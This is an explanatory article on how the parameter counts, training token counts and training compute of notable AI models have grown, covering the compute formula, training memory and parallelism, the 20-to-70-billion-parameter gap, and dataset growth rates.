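# Trends in the parameter counts and training dataset sizes of notable AI models

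## What parameters and training tokens are, and how they set training compute

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set from data during training. Researchers describe a model's scale mainly by its number of parameters and the amount of data used to train it. For language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), the amount of data is counted in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, can be estimated from these two counts and accounts for much of the cost of training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives about 100 million parameters for a leading language model of 2018 and 175 billion for GPT-3 two years later.

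Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, keeps a public database of 3,731 models. It lists each model's parameters, dataset size, passes over the data and training compute where its staff can find or estimate them. They have parameters for 64 percent of the models, compute for 38 percent and passes for 22 percent. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically important or cost more than a million dollars to develop, and 1,128 of the models qualify.

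### Parameters and tokens

All the large AI systems use neural networks, which pass numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight is a parameter. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights. Epoch AI also counts biases, which are constants the layer adds to its sums, but they hardly affect the total in a large model.

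At the start of training, the parameters have random values. The computer feeds a batch of examples to the model, compares its outputs with the right answers, works out which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It then repeats this with the next batch. For a language model, the right answer is the next token in a piece of text, so almost any text can serve as training data without anyone labeling it.

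A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and the space before a word is usually part of that word's token. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows one of the company's tokenizers splitting "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Ordinary prose needs fewer tokens per word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word.

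That ratio is an average that varies with the text and the tokenizer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of web pages with 16.2 billion words that came to 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. Meta changed tokenizers between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which raised the average on a sample of English from 3.17 to 3.94 characters per token, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). English text that made a trillion tokens for Llama 2 would make about 800 billion for Llama 3. Differences of that size matter little beside growth by factors of ten, but a 20 percent gap between two models' token counts may reflect only a difference in tokenizers. Some older records also count words instead of tokens.

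### Datasets, passes and tokens processed

Dataset size is the number of distinct data points in the training set. One run through the training data is a pass, which technical papers call an "epoch", also the institute's name. The number of tokens processed is the dataset size times the number of passes, so three passes through a dataset of one trillion tokens process three trillion tokens.

In real training runs, developers repeat some sources more than others. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five sources, and they sampled more often from the ones they thought were better. Their paper gives the size of each source and the number of passes over it, and the last column below is the product of the two.

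| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Passes | Tokens processed (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 | 0.44 | 180 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 | 2.9 | 55 |
| Books1 | 12 | 1.9 | 23 |
| Books2 | 55 | 0.43 | 24 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3.4 | 10 |
| Total | 499 | | 292 |

The products add up to slightly less than 300 billion, a gap that rounding in the inputs can explain. A more important problem is that "the size of GPT-3's dataset" is ambiguous. Brown and colleagues had 499 billion tokens available, but more than half of the Common Crawl text was never used in training, so the model saw only about 238 billion distinct tokens. A database could reasonably list either figure, but training compute depends on the 300 billion total, which includes repeats.

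Repeating training data is more common now than it was in 2020. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, describe it as standard practice, since developers are running out of fresh human-written text. They define the repetition rate, or number of passes through the data, as R = T/U, where T is the total number of training tokens and U the number of unique ones. A further pass uses as much compute as the first but teaches the model less. To measure how much less, they held T fixed, cut U and repeated the remaining data. In models that use all their parameters on every token, the error on unseen text rose slightly at eight passes and sharply beyond 64. These models were small, with between 80 million and one billion parameters in use per token, and the larger ones got worse after fewer passes, so the thresholds may well be lower for a model the size of GPT-3.

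### Where a Transformer's parameters sit

Nearly all large language models are Transformers, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The simplest kind, a dense Transformer, uses all its parameters on every token. A Transformer turns each token into a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The list then goes through L layers of the same shape, each with two parts.

The attention part brings in information from the other tokens in the passage. It holds four square matrices (tables of weights) of d rows and d columns. Three of them produce what researchers call the queries, keys and values, which determine how much each token draws on each of the others and what it takes from them; the fourth combines the results. That makes 4d² weights. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. One matrix expands the list from d numbers to 4d and another shrinks it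 back to d, for 4d² + 4d² = 8d² weights. A layer therefore holds 12d², and the whole stack comes to the approximation that Kaplan and colleagues use:

parameters ≈ 12 × L × d²

Doubling a model's depth L doubles its parameters, while doubling its width d quadruples them. The second-largest version of GPT-3 has 40 layers and a width of 5,140. The largest has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so it is about 2.4 times as deep and as wide, and has nearly 14 times the parameters.

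The sum for the largest GPT-3 model is as follows. The two small entries at the end are embedding tables, which hold d numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and each of the 2,048 positions in a passage, respectively.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 × 96 × 12,288² | 57.98 |
| Feed-forward | 8 × 96 × 12,288² | 115.96 |
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 12,288 | 0.62 |
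| Position embeddings | 2,048 × 12,288 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 174.6 |

Brown and colleagues also use 174.6 billion parameters in their compute calculation, a figure usually rounded to 175 billion. The approximation without embeddings gives 173.9 billion, less than half a percent lower.

Leaving the embeddings out of a parameter count is much less accurate for small models, because the vocabulary table has as many rows as in a large model while the layers are tiny. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that this count is 93.5 percent too low for a model with 5.2 million parameters and 8.4 percent too low for one with 900 million.

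Newer models depart from the standard proportions, but the rule of 12d² parameters per layer, where d is the width, still holds fairly well. Llama 3 405B, Meta's dense model of 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the rule gives 12 × 126 × 16,384², or 406 billion parameters. Its key and value matrices are a sixteenth of their usual size, which leaves about 2.1d² for attention. Its feed-forward part has three matrices instead of two, with an inner width of 3.25d, which makes 9.75d². The total is 11.9d² per layer, which is close to 12d² partly by coincidence.

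### Total and active parameters

A sparse model, or mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters on each token. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, has 405 billion of both.

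A model's compute depends on its active parameters, while its memory use depends on its total parameters. Jha and colleagues found that the harm from repeated data also depends on the total. Their sparse models began to suffer at four passes over the data, and the harm grew as the models stored more parameters for the same number in use. Headlines usually give the total. *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, Epoch AI's 2021 survey of 139 systems, warned that a mixture of experts can reach a very high count with far less compute per parameter, so sparse and dense models are hardly comparable on this measure.

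### From parameters and tokens to training compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. They estimate the total by counting how many times training uses each weight.

Each weight w in a matrix connects an input x to an output y. When the model processes a token, the computer multiplies x by w and adds the product to the running sum for y. The forward computation, which produces a prediction, therefore takes two operations per weight per token.

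Learning requires a backward computation as well, in which the computer starts from the error and works back through the layers. At each weight it needs two results. One is how the error would change with w, so that it can adjust w, and it gets this by multiplying the error signal at y by x and adding the product to a total over many tokens. The other is how the error would change with x, which it must hand back to the layer before, and for this it multiplies the error signal at y by w and adds the product to a sum over all outputs. Each result takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward computation costs four operations per weight, twice the forward cost. Two and four make six:

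training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens processed

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ because they use 174.6 billion parameters in the same calculation. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about ten years to do this.

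When a developer publishes the hardware and hours used for training, they provide an independent check on the formula. Epoch AI's entry for Llama 2 70B, a dense model from 2023, includes both calculations. By the formula, 70 billion parameters and one pass over two trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta used 1.72 million chip-hours on hardware with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that peak, the total is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a difference of about 9 percent. Epoch AI's methods documentation, *Estimation*, favors counting operations when both methods are available, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about how busy the chips were.

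The formula counts only active parameters, which in a sparse model can be far fewer than the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, describes the data behind Trinity Large, a sparse model with 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters and a training corpus of 17 trillion tokens. With the active count, the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around a thirtieth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta budgeted for Llama 3 405B. Using the total by mistake would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, more than Meta's budget.

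Looking up a row in an embedding table takes no arithmetic, so Epoch AI counts it as zero FLOP. A model that consists mostly of such tables, as recommendation systems do, therefore has far more parameters than its compute would suggest. The formula omits the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which uses no weights. Kaplan and colleagues' estimate puts this work at n/(12d) of the rest, where n is the number of tokens in a passage and d is the length of the vector that represents each token. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens, the fraction is 1.4 percent. For Llama 3 405B, it is about 4 percent at 8,192 tokens, but Meta's paper also lists a stage of training with passages of 131,072 tokens, where the fraction is two-thirds. The shortcut of six operations works well for the usual short passages but underestimates compute for very long ones.

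### How growth rates combine and convert

Training compute depends on the product of parameters and tokens, so their growth factors multiply. Google's PaLM of 2022 had 540 billion parameters and processed 780 billion tokens, which is 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens of GPT-3. Multiplying these gives about 8, which matches the ratio of the two models' compute in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). More tokens can also offset fewer parameters. The same paper lists Gopher, a model from the AI company DeepMind, with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion tokens. DeepMind's later Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the tokens, and its training compute was almost the same, at 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP compared with 5.5 × 10²³ for Gopher.

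Multiplying growth factors over many years is awkward, so forecasters often work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Growth by a factor of g is log₁₀ g OOMs, which lets forecasters add growth rates instead of multiplying them. From GPT-3 to PaLM, parameters grew by 0.49 OOM and tokens by 0.41, so compute grew by 0.90 OOM. The two models appeared just under two years apart, so compute grew by a little under 0.5 OOM per year, or about threefold per year.

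Other authors prefer doubling times. A quantity that grows by r OOM per year doubles every 3.6/r months, since a doubling is 0.301 OOM.

| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 20.5 |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 12 |
| 3 times | 0.48 | 7.6 |
| 4 times | 0.60 | 6 |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 5.2 |
| 10 times | 1.00 | 3.6 |

Doubling times can make a wide range look narrow. Epoch AI's 2021 survey found that the doubling time of language models' parameter counts fell, at some point between 2016 and 2018, from about a year and a half to "between 4 to 8 months". Eight months means 2.8 times per year and four months means eight times per year. After four years the slower rate has multiplied the size of a model by 64 and the faster one by 4,096. (Elsewhere the same survey offers an estimate by eye of three to five months, and three months would be sixteen times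 per year.)

Doubling times do not add. Suppose parameters double every 12 months and tokens processed triple every year, doubling every 7.6 months. Compute then grows sixfold per year, or 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 orders of magnitude, and doubles every 4.6 months.

When growth in training compute is calculated from growth in parameters and training tokens, only active parameters, the ones used to process each token, should be counted. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, 2.8 times as many as DeepSeek-V2's 236 billion, but active parameters rose only from 21 billion to 37 billion between the two models. Each training token therefore took about 1.8 times as much compute.

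## The growth of dense language models from BERT to PaLM, 2018–2022

The largest dense language model grew from about 117 million parameters in June 2018 (OpenAI's GPT-1) to 540 billion in April 2022 (Google's PaLM). This is about a 4,600-fold increase, or 0.96 orders of magnitude per year. The table lists the main models of the period, and its last column gives the ratio of each model's size to that of the largest earlier model.

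| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (billion) | Multiple of previous largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 0.117 | |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | September 2019 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 | 1.3 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 10.3 |
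| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 1.02 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 530 | 3.0 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 0.5 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 1.02 |

The record parameter count rose 1,500-fold in the 23 months from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but only threefold in the 23 months from GPT-3 to PaLM. The largest single increase came with GPT-3, which was ten times the size of a model Microsoft had announced three months earlier.

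Most of the counts come from the developers' own papers. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan et al.) describes GPT-1 as having 12 layers, a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. By the rule of 12 × L × d², the layers have 85 million parameters, and the embedding tables add 31 million, for a total of 116 million. The GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), lists 117 million for a model of the same design. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang et al., 2018) presents a version with 110 million parameters, built to match GPT-1's size, as well as the larger one in the table.

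The Turing-NLG figure comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), whose software Microsoft used to train the model. The Jurassic-1 figure comes from the Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) also gives 540 billion parameters for PaLM but mistakenly attributes the size to a sparse design. PaLM's training compute was about eight times GPT-3's, which fits the formula only if every token passes through all 540 billion parameters.

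The models in the table differ in training task and architecture. The GPT models predict the next token, while BERT fills in words hidden in a passage, using the text on both sides. T5 has one stack of layers to read its input and another to write its output. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) notes that this layout takes twice as many parameters as a single stack, so T5's count of 11 billion overstates its lead over Megatron-LM.

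Developers had reason to expect larger models to perform better. Brown and colleagues observed that each increase in size, up to 17 billion parameters, had improved the models' generated text or their scores on downstream tasks, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow. The practical obstacle to building larger models was memory.

### Why a large model does not fit on one chip

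Developers train large models on GPUs, which are processors that do many multiplications at once, or on Google's equivalent, the TPU. NVIDIA's V100, a common GPU in 2019, had up to 32 gigabytes of memory. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up 3 gigabytes when stored as two-byte numbers. Rajbhandari and colleagues explain why the model still did not fit on one V100 during training.

For each weight, the computer also stores a gradient, which indicates how the error would change if the weight changed. Adam, the usual optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into updates), tracks a running average of each gradient and another of its square. It also needs a four-byte copy of the weight, because many updates are so small that a two-byte number would round them away.

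| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, two-byte copy | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| Weight, four-byte copy | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of its square | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-2 needs 24 gigabytes. The computer must also keep each layer's outputs, called activations, until the backward computation has used them. For a batch of 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens, these take roughly 60 gigabytes. Developers can discard most activations and recompute them when needed, which cuts this to about 8 gigabytes but increases computation by a third. That brings the total to 32 gigabytes, the chip's entire memory, and temporary buffers can take another 6. In practice, standard software ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi et al., 2019) used a 1.2-billion-parameter model as its single-GPU baseline.

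By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 would need 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill 88 such GPUs before any activations are stored. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) allows 20 bytes per parameter because it also counts a four-byte copy of the gradient. That model needed 10.6 terabytes, which would fill 133 of the newer 80-gigabyte GPUs. DeepMind saved memory on Gopher by keeping only the two-byte weights, without the precise copy. The weights and Adam's two averages came to 2.5 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), compared with 16 gibibytes on each TPU core. But Rae and colleagues later found that their rounding method did not fully match the quality of training with precise copies.

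### Splitting the work across chips

Data parallelism is the oldest way to train a model on many chips. Each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch, and the GPUs then average their gradients so that all copies make the same update. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs, so developers combined it with three ways of dividing the model itself.

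In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the weights of each layer. The feed-forward part of a layer expands a token's list of d numbers to 4d, applies a fixed function to each of them, and shrinks the list back to d. The method of Shoeybi and colleagues can split this work between two GPUs.

1. Each GPU holds half the columns of the first matrix and computes 2d of the 4d numbers.
2. Each GPU applies the curve to its own numbers. It can do so without waiting for the other, because each of those numbers is already complete.
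3. Each GPU holds the half of the second matrix that takes those 2d numbers as input, and computes a partial sum for each of the d outputs.
4. The GPUs exchange their partial sums and add them up.

Cutting the first matrix the other way would leave each GPU with only partial sums before step 2. The GPUs would need an extra exchange to add these up, because applying the curve to each partial sum and then adding gives a different result from applying it to the total. Attention consists of separate units called heads, so the GPUs can divide the heads among themselves and combine their results at the end. Each layer needs two exchanges in the forward computation and two in the backward one.

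Shoeybi and colleagues split their 8.3-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is about 17 gigabytes of weights, gradients and optimizer state on each GPU. They ran 64 such groups in parallel, 512 GPUs in all, and reached 76 percent of the speed that perfect scaling from one GPU would have given. However, the GPUs in each group have to exchange data at every layer, which requires very fast connections that exist mainly between GPUs in the same server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers in the same way, the GPUs ran at less than 5 percent of their peak speed.

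**Splitting layers.** Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a consecutive block of layers. One stage finishes its layers and passes the activations to the next. Only these activations travel between stages, so slower connections between servers are good enough. The difficulty is that later stages have nothing to do while the first batch works its way through, and earlier stages stand idle at the end. To reduce the waste, developers divide each batch into many small pieces and send them through one after another. Smith and colleagues give the share of the ideal speed that this achieves as:

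efficiency = M / (M + P − 1)

where M is the number of pieces and P the number of stages. With 35 stages and one piece, efficiency is 1/35, or about 3 percent. With 140 pieces it is 80 percent, and with 280 pieces 89 percent.

Processing a batch in pieces also saves memory, because a GPU can discard each piece's activations before it starts the next. The accumulated gradients are the same as if the whole batch were processed together. Smith and colleagues calculate that the activations for a batch of 1,920 passages would take 16.9 terabytes if the passages were processed together and 8.8 gigabytes if they were processed one at a time.

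**Splitting the optimizer state.** Data parallelism wastes memory because every GPU stores identical copies of everything. Under the ZeRO method, each GPU computes gradients as before but keeps the optimizer's numbers for only a fraction of the weights. It updates that fraction and sends the result to the others. The optimizer's numbers account for 12 of the 16 bytes, so this step alone cuts memory almost fourfold. The GPUs can then divide the gradients in the same way, and finally the weights, which they fetch from one another when they need them. For 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, the example that Rajbhandari and colleagues use, the sums are:

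| Divided among the 64 GPUs | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | Gigabytes on each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 120 |
| Optimizer state | 4.19 | 31.4 |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 2.22 | 16.6 |
| Optimizer state, gradients and weights | 0.25 | 1.9 |

The first two divisions need no more communication than ordinary data parallelism, and the third increases communication by about half. Rajbhandari and colleagues first built a version with only the first two. They calculated that with all three, a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, but that training it on the hardware of the time could take more than a year, so computing speed would have replaced memory as the limit.

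The largest models combined these techniques. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG occupied 280 GPUs, split into 35 pipeline stages, and each stage divided its matrices among the eight GPUs of one server. A copy took up 10.6 terabytes, or about 38 gigabytes per GPU, a little under half of each GPU's memory. The developers ran several copies in parallel. One update took 60.1 seconds on 280 servers and 44.4 seconds on 420, so 50 percent more hardware made training about 35 percent faster. DeepMind had faster links between its TPUs, so it used pipelines only between blocks of 1,024 chips.

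### What the larger models gained

The GPT-2 paper gives an early comparison of four sizes of the same model, all trained on the same 40 gigabytes of web text. In one test, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, a word that makes sense only with a long stretch of earlier text. In another, it chooses a missing common noun in a children's book from ten options.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Missing common noun accuracy |
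|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| 1,542 million | 63.2% | 93.3% |

Scores on the harder test kept rising with model size, though by less each time, while scores on the easier test stopped improving at 762 million parameters.

Training method and architecture affected performance as well as size. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, GPT-1 averaged 75.1 points, the equally large BERT-Base 79.6 and the three times larger BERT-Large 82.1. BERT's new training method and its ability to use context on both sides therefore added 4.5 points, and tripling the parameters added 2.5. Shoeybi and colleagues found that BERT-style models got worse beyond a certain size, but that scores rose steadily with size once they changed the position of a normalization step within each layer.

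GPT-3 brought a larger change in how people could use a language model. Earlier developers usually trained a model further for each task on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put a task description and between 10 and 100 examples in the prompt and left the parameters unchanged, a method called few-shot learning. On CoQA, where the model answers a series of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 without examples. GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with many. The 71.2 percent was the best published result for models that answer from memory, including those with task-specific training.

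Larger GPT-3 models benefited more from examples. Averaged over 42 tests, few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores with model size, though Brown and colleagues warn against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark. The full-size model did poorly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another and on some reading comprehension tests, and on most tasks it still trailed the best specially trained systems.

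GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than GPT-2, so its advantage does not come from parameters alone. The Gopher experiments isolate the effect of size better, since Rae and colleagues trained six models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The gains from size were largest in reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognizing toxic language, and smaller in logic and mathematics. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81 percent of the tasks with comparable results. Larger models were also more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text, even though they were better at recognizing it.

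PaLM continued this growth. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* reports that it achieved state-of-the-art few-shot results, close to human performance on four tasks. Since PaLM was also trained on more tokens than GPT-3, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from its extra parameters.

### Growth across all notable models

The sequence above follows only the record-holders. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) measured growth across 238 notable models from 1952 to 2022, including vision, game-playing and other systems. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of size against time for the years before 2018 and another for the years after. They also tried splitting the later models into those below 20 billion parameters and those above 70 billion. R² is the share of the variation in log size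 that the date explains, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Models | Number | Growth (OOM per year) | Doubling time (months) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39.1 | 0.62 |
| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.31 |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion | 102 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 2018–2022, above 70 billion | 27 | 0 | 209 | 0.00 |

The rate of 0.9 OOM per year is close to the 0.96 for the record-holding dense models, but with an R² of 0.31, the date is a weak predictor of any one model's size, since small and large models were appearing at the same time. The group above 70 billion also includes sparse models of over a trillion parameters, such as Google's Switch Transformer. Villalobos and colleagues note that among language models above the gap, size seems to decline over time, and that the trend becomes flat once they remove Switch and GShard, another early sparse model.

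The upper group thus showed no measurable growth from 2020 to 2022, which fits the slow rise from GPT-3 to PaLM. Villalobos and colleagues note, however, that dividing so few models by both date and size risks overfitting. Sorting models by size before measuring growth in size also pushes the slopes toward zero, because the lower group excludes models above 20 billion parameters and the upper group excludes those below 70 billion. The slope of 0.5 for the smaller models therefore probably underestimates how fast typical models were growing.

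It is less certain why growth sped up around 2018. Earlier work had found that training compute accelerated around 2015, three years before model size did. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects a shift of interest toward language models, which have many parameters relative to the compute they use. In its 2021 survey, Epoch AI also suggested that researchers may have realized that larger models worked better, or that the Transformer may have benefited more from added size than earlier designs did.

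### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Between GPT-3's release in 2020 and mid-2022, developers published many language models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but very few in between. The researcher Derek Jones first noticed this gap. Villalobos and colleagues left a 52-billion-parameter model from the AI company Anthropic out of their dataset because it did not meet their criteria, and a 62-billion version of PaLM because they recorded only the largest model in each paper. Still, they found it surprising that so few papers had a largest model in this range.

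"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" tested whether chance could explain the gap in model sizes by simulating sizes as a single exponential trend with random scatter. Each of the 10,000 simulations drew 238 sizes on the real release dates and measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. The probability of a gap as wide as the real one was about 10⁻⁵ for all models, 0.02 for language models alone and 0.23 for the "other" category, which includes multimodal and recommendation systems. The paper concluded that the gap was real and mainly a feature of language models.

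The figure of 10⁻⁵ is weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest nonzero frequency that 10,000 simulations can produce is 10⁻⁴, so a lower figure must be extrapolated. The simulated models also follow one steady trend, whereas growth among the real models sped up sharply in 2018, so the test may partly be rejecting the assumption of a steady trend. The figure of 0.02 for language models, based on 71 models of which 12 were above the gap, is more relevant. It suggests something unusual but is not overwhelming evidence.

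Villalobos and colleagues considered five explanations:

- **Special hardware.** Jones suggested that above about 50 billion parameters it becomes cheaper to use custom-built computers than to rent. But most models on both sides of the gap ran on chips that anyone could rent from cloud providers.
- **Training across servers.** A server with 16 GPUs of 32 gigabytes has 512 gigabytes of memory, enough in principle for 32 billion parameters at 16 bytes each and in practice for about 20 billion. Beyond that, developers must split the model across servers, which takes a good deal of engineering. Once they have paid that cost, they may as well build something much larger. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that the threshold exists but doubted that it mattered much, because the practitioners they wrote to did not mention it as a major factor.
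- **Running the finished model.** A single GPU could run a 20-billion-parameter model but not one of 40 billion. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. On the other hand, Meta released OPT-175B to widen access to large models, even though running it took 16 GPUs.
- **Unequal resources.** Rich companies might build the big models and everyone else the small ones. However, DeepMind, Microsoft and Google also published models below the gap, and this explanation does not account for their avoiding the middle.
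- **Competition with GPT-3.** GPT-3 was ten times larger than its predecessors, so anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text needed a model at least as big or a new idea. Others worked on different problems, such as Arabic or Japanese text, for which a small model was enough.

They judged the last explanation the best supported, since most models above the gap were notable for record results in text generation, whether in English, Chinese or Korean. Its weakness is that earlier jumps in size should have left gaps too. Word2Vec, a 2013 system for representing words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times larger than earlier language models, and no gap followed. Villalobos and colleagues argued, without claiming to settle the matter, that the jump to GPT-3 was different because it also raised training costs considerably and came when researchers had begun to take scaling laws seriously.

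The gap was already narrowing when they wrote. It spanned a full order of magnitude when GPT-3 appeared, 0.61 orders of magnitude after the release of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and 0.54 after EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. They expected it to disappear within a couple of years, and developers did move into the range. The largest version of Meta's first Llama model, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters. The Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B later that year, and Google released Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, in 2024. Each was the largest model in its paper, so it would count under the rule that excluded the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. All three were also general-purpose text generators, which had seemed to need at least 175 billion parameters to compete with GPT-3. By then developers knew from Chinchilla that a smaller model trained on more tokens could outperform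 a larger one.

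## The growth of text datasets for language models

As the largest dense models grew to 540 billion parameters, developers also trained language models on more text. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 per year. An accompanying table lists 199 models, from a small Johns Hopkins University research model in September 2010 to OpenAI's two gpt-oss models in August 2025. Most handle only text, and a few also handle images.

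### From GPT-1 to Qwen3

The table below lists seven general-purpose models, ending with Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. OpenAI gave the size of GPT-1's data in words and GPT-2's in gigabytes, so those two figures are converted to tokens at 0.75 words per token and 200 million words per gigabyte.

| Model | Developer | Date | Dataset size (billion tokens) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
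| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1.3 | |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 10.7 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 499 | 47 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1,400 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 2,000 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15,000 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36,000 | 2.4 |

Dataset size grew about 27,000-fold from GPT-1 to Qwen3, a factor of 4.4 per year over just under seven years. Growth was slower after GPT-3, with a 72-fold increase to Qwen3 in just under five years, or a factor of 2.4 per year. Counting only the roughly 238 billion distinct tokens that GPT-3 saw raises that factor to 2.8.

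Some of these seven models did not have the largest training dataset when they were released. Epoch AI lists a 2016 Google translation system at 390 billion words, slightly more than GPT-3's 374 billion, and Google's mT5 reached a trillion in October 2020, 17 months before Chinchilla.

Public figures for 2026 are scarce. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. The sparse model Trinity Large has a reported training dataset of 17 trillion tokens, less than half the size of Qwen3's. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens therefore remains the largest published figure, though the leading closed models may well have passed it.

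### How the rate depends on the choice of models

Epoch AI's rate matches an ordinary least-squares line through the logarithms of all 199 dataset sizes, which rises by 0.56 orders of magnitude per year. The line gives every model the same weight, whether it ran on one GPU or on thousands. In 39 of the entries, the training set has about 0.9 million, 2 million or 100 million words. These are standard datasets that researchers reused to compare model designs, and the last such entry dates from June 2022. The table has almost no small models after that, which is part of the reason the average rises.

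In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues used the same database but kept only large language models, about 80 of them. They found that training datasets grew by a factor of 2.4 per year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. The next table compares their result with least-squares fits to different parts of Epoch AI's table.

| Models | Number | Growth per year |
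|---|---|---|
| All entries, September 2010 to August 2025 | 199 | 3.7 times |
| All entries since January 2020 | 120 | 6.0 times |
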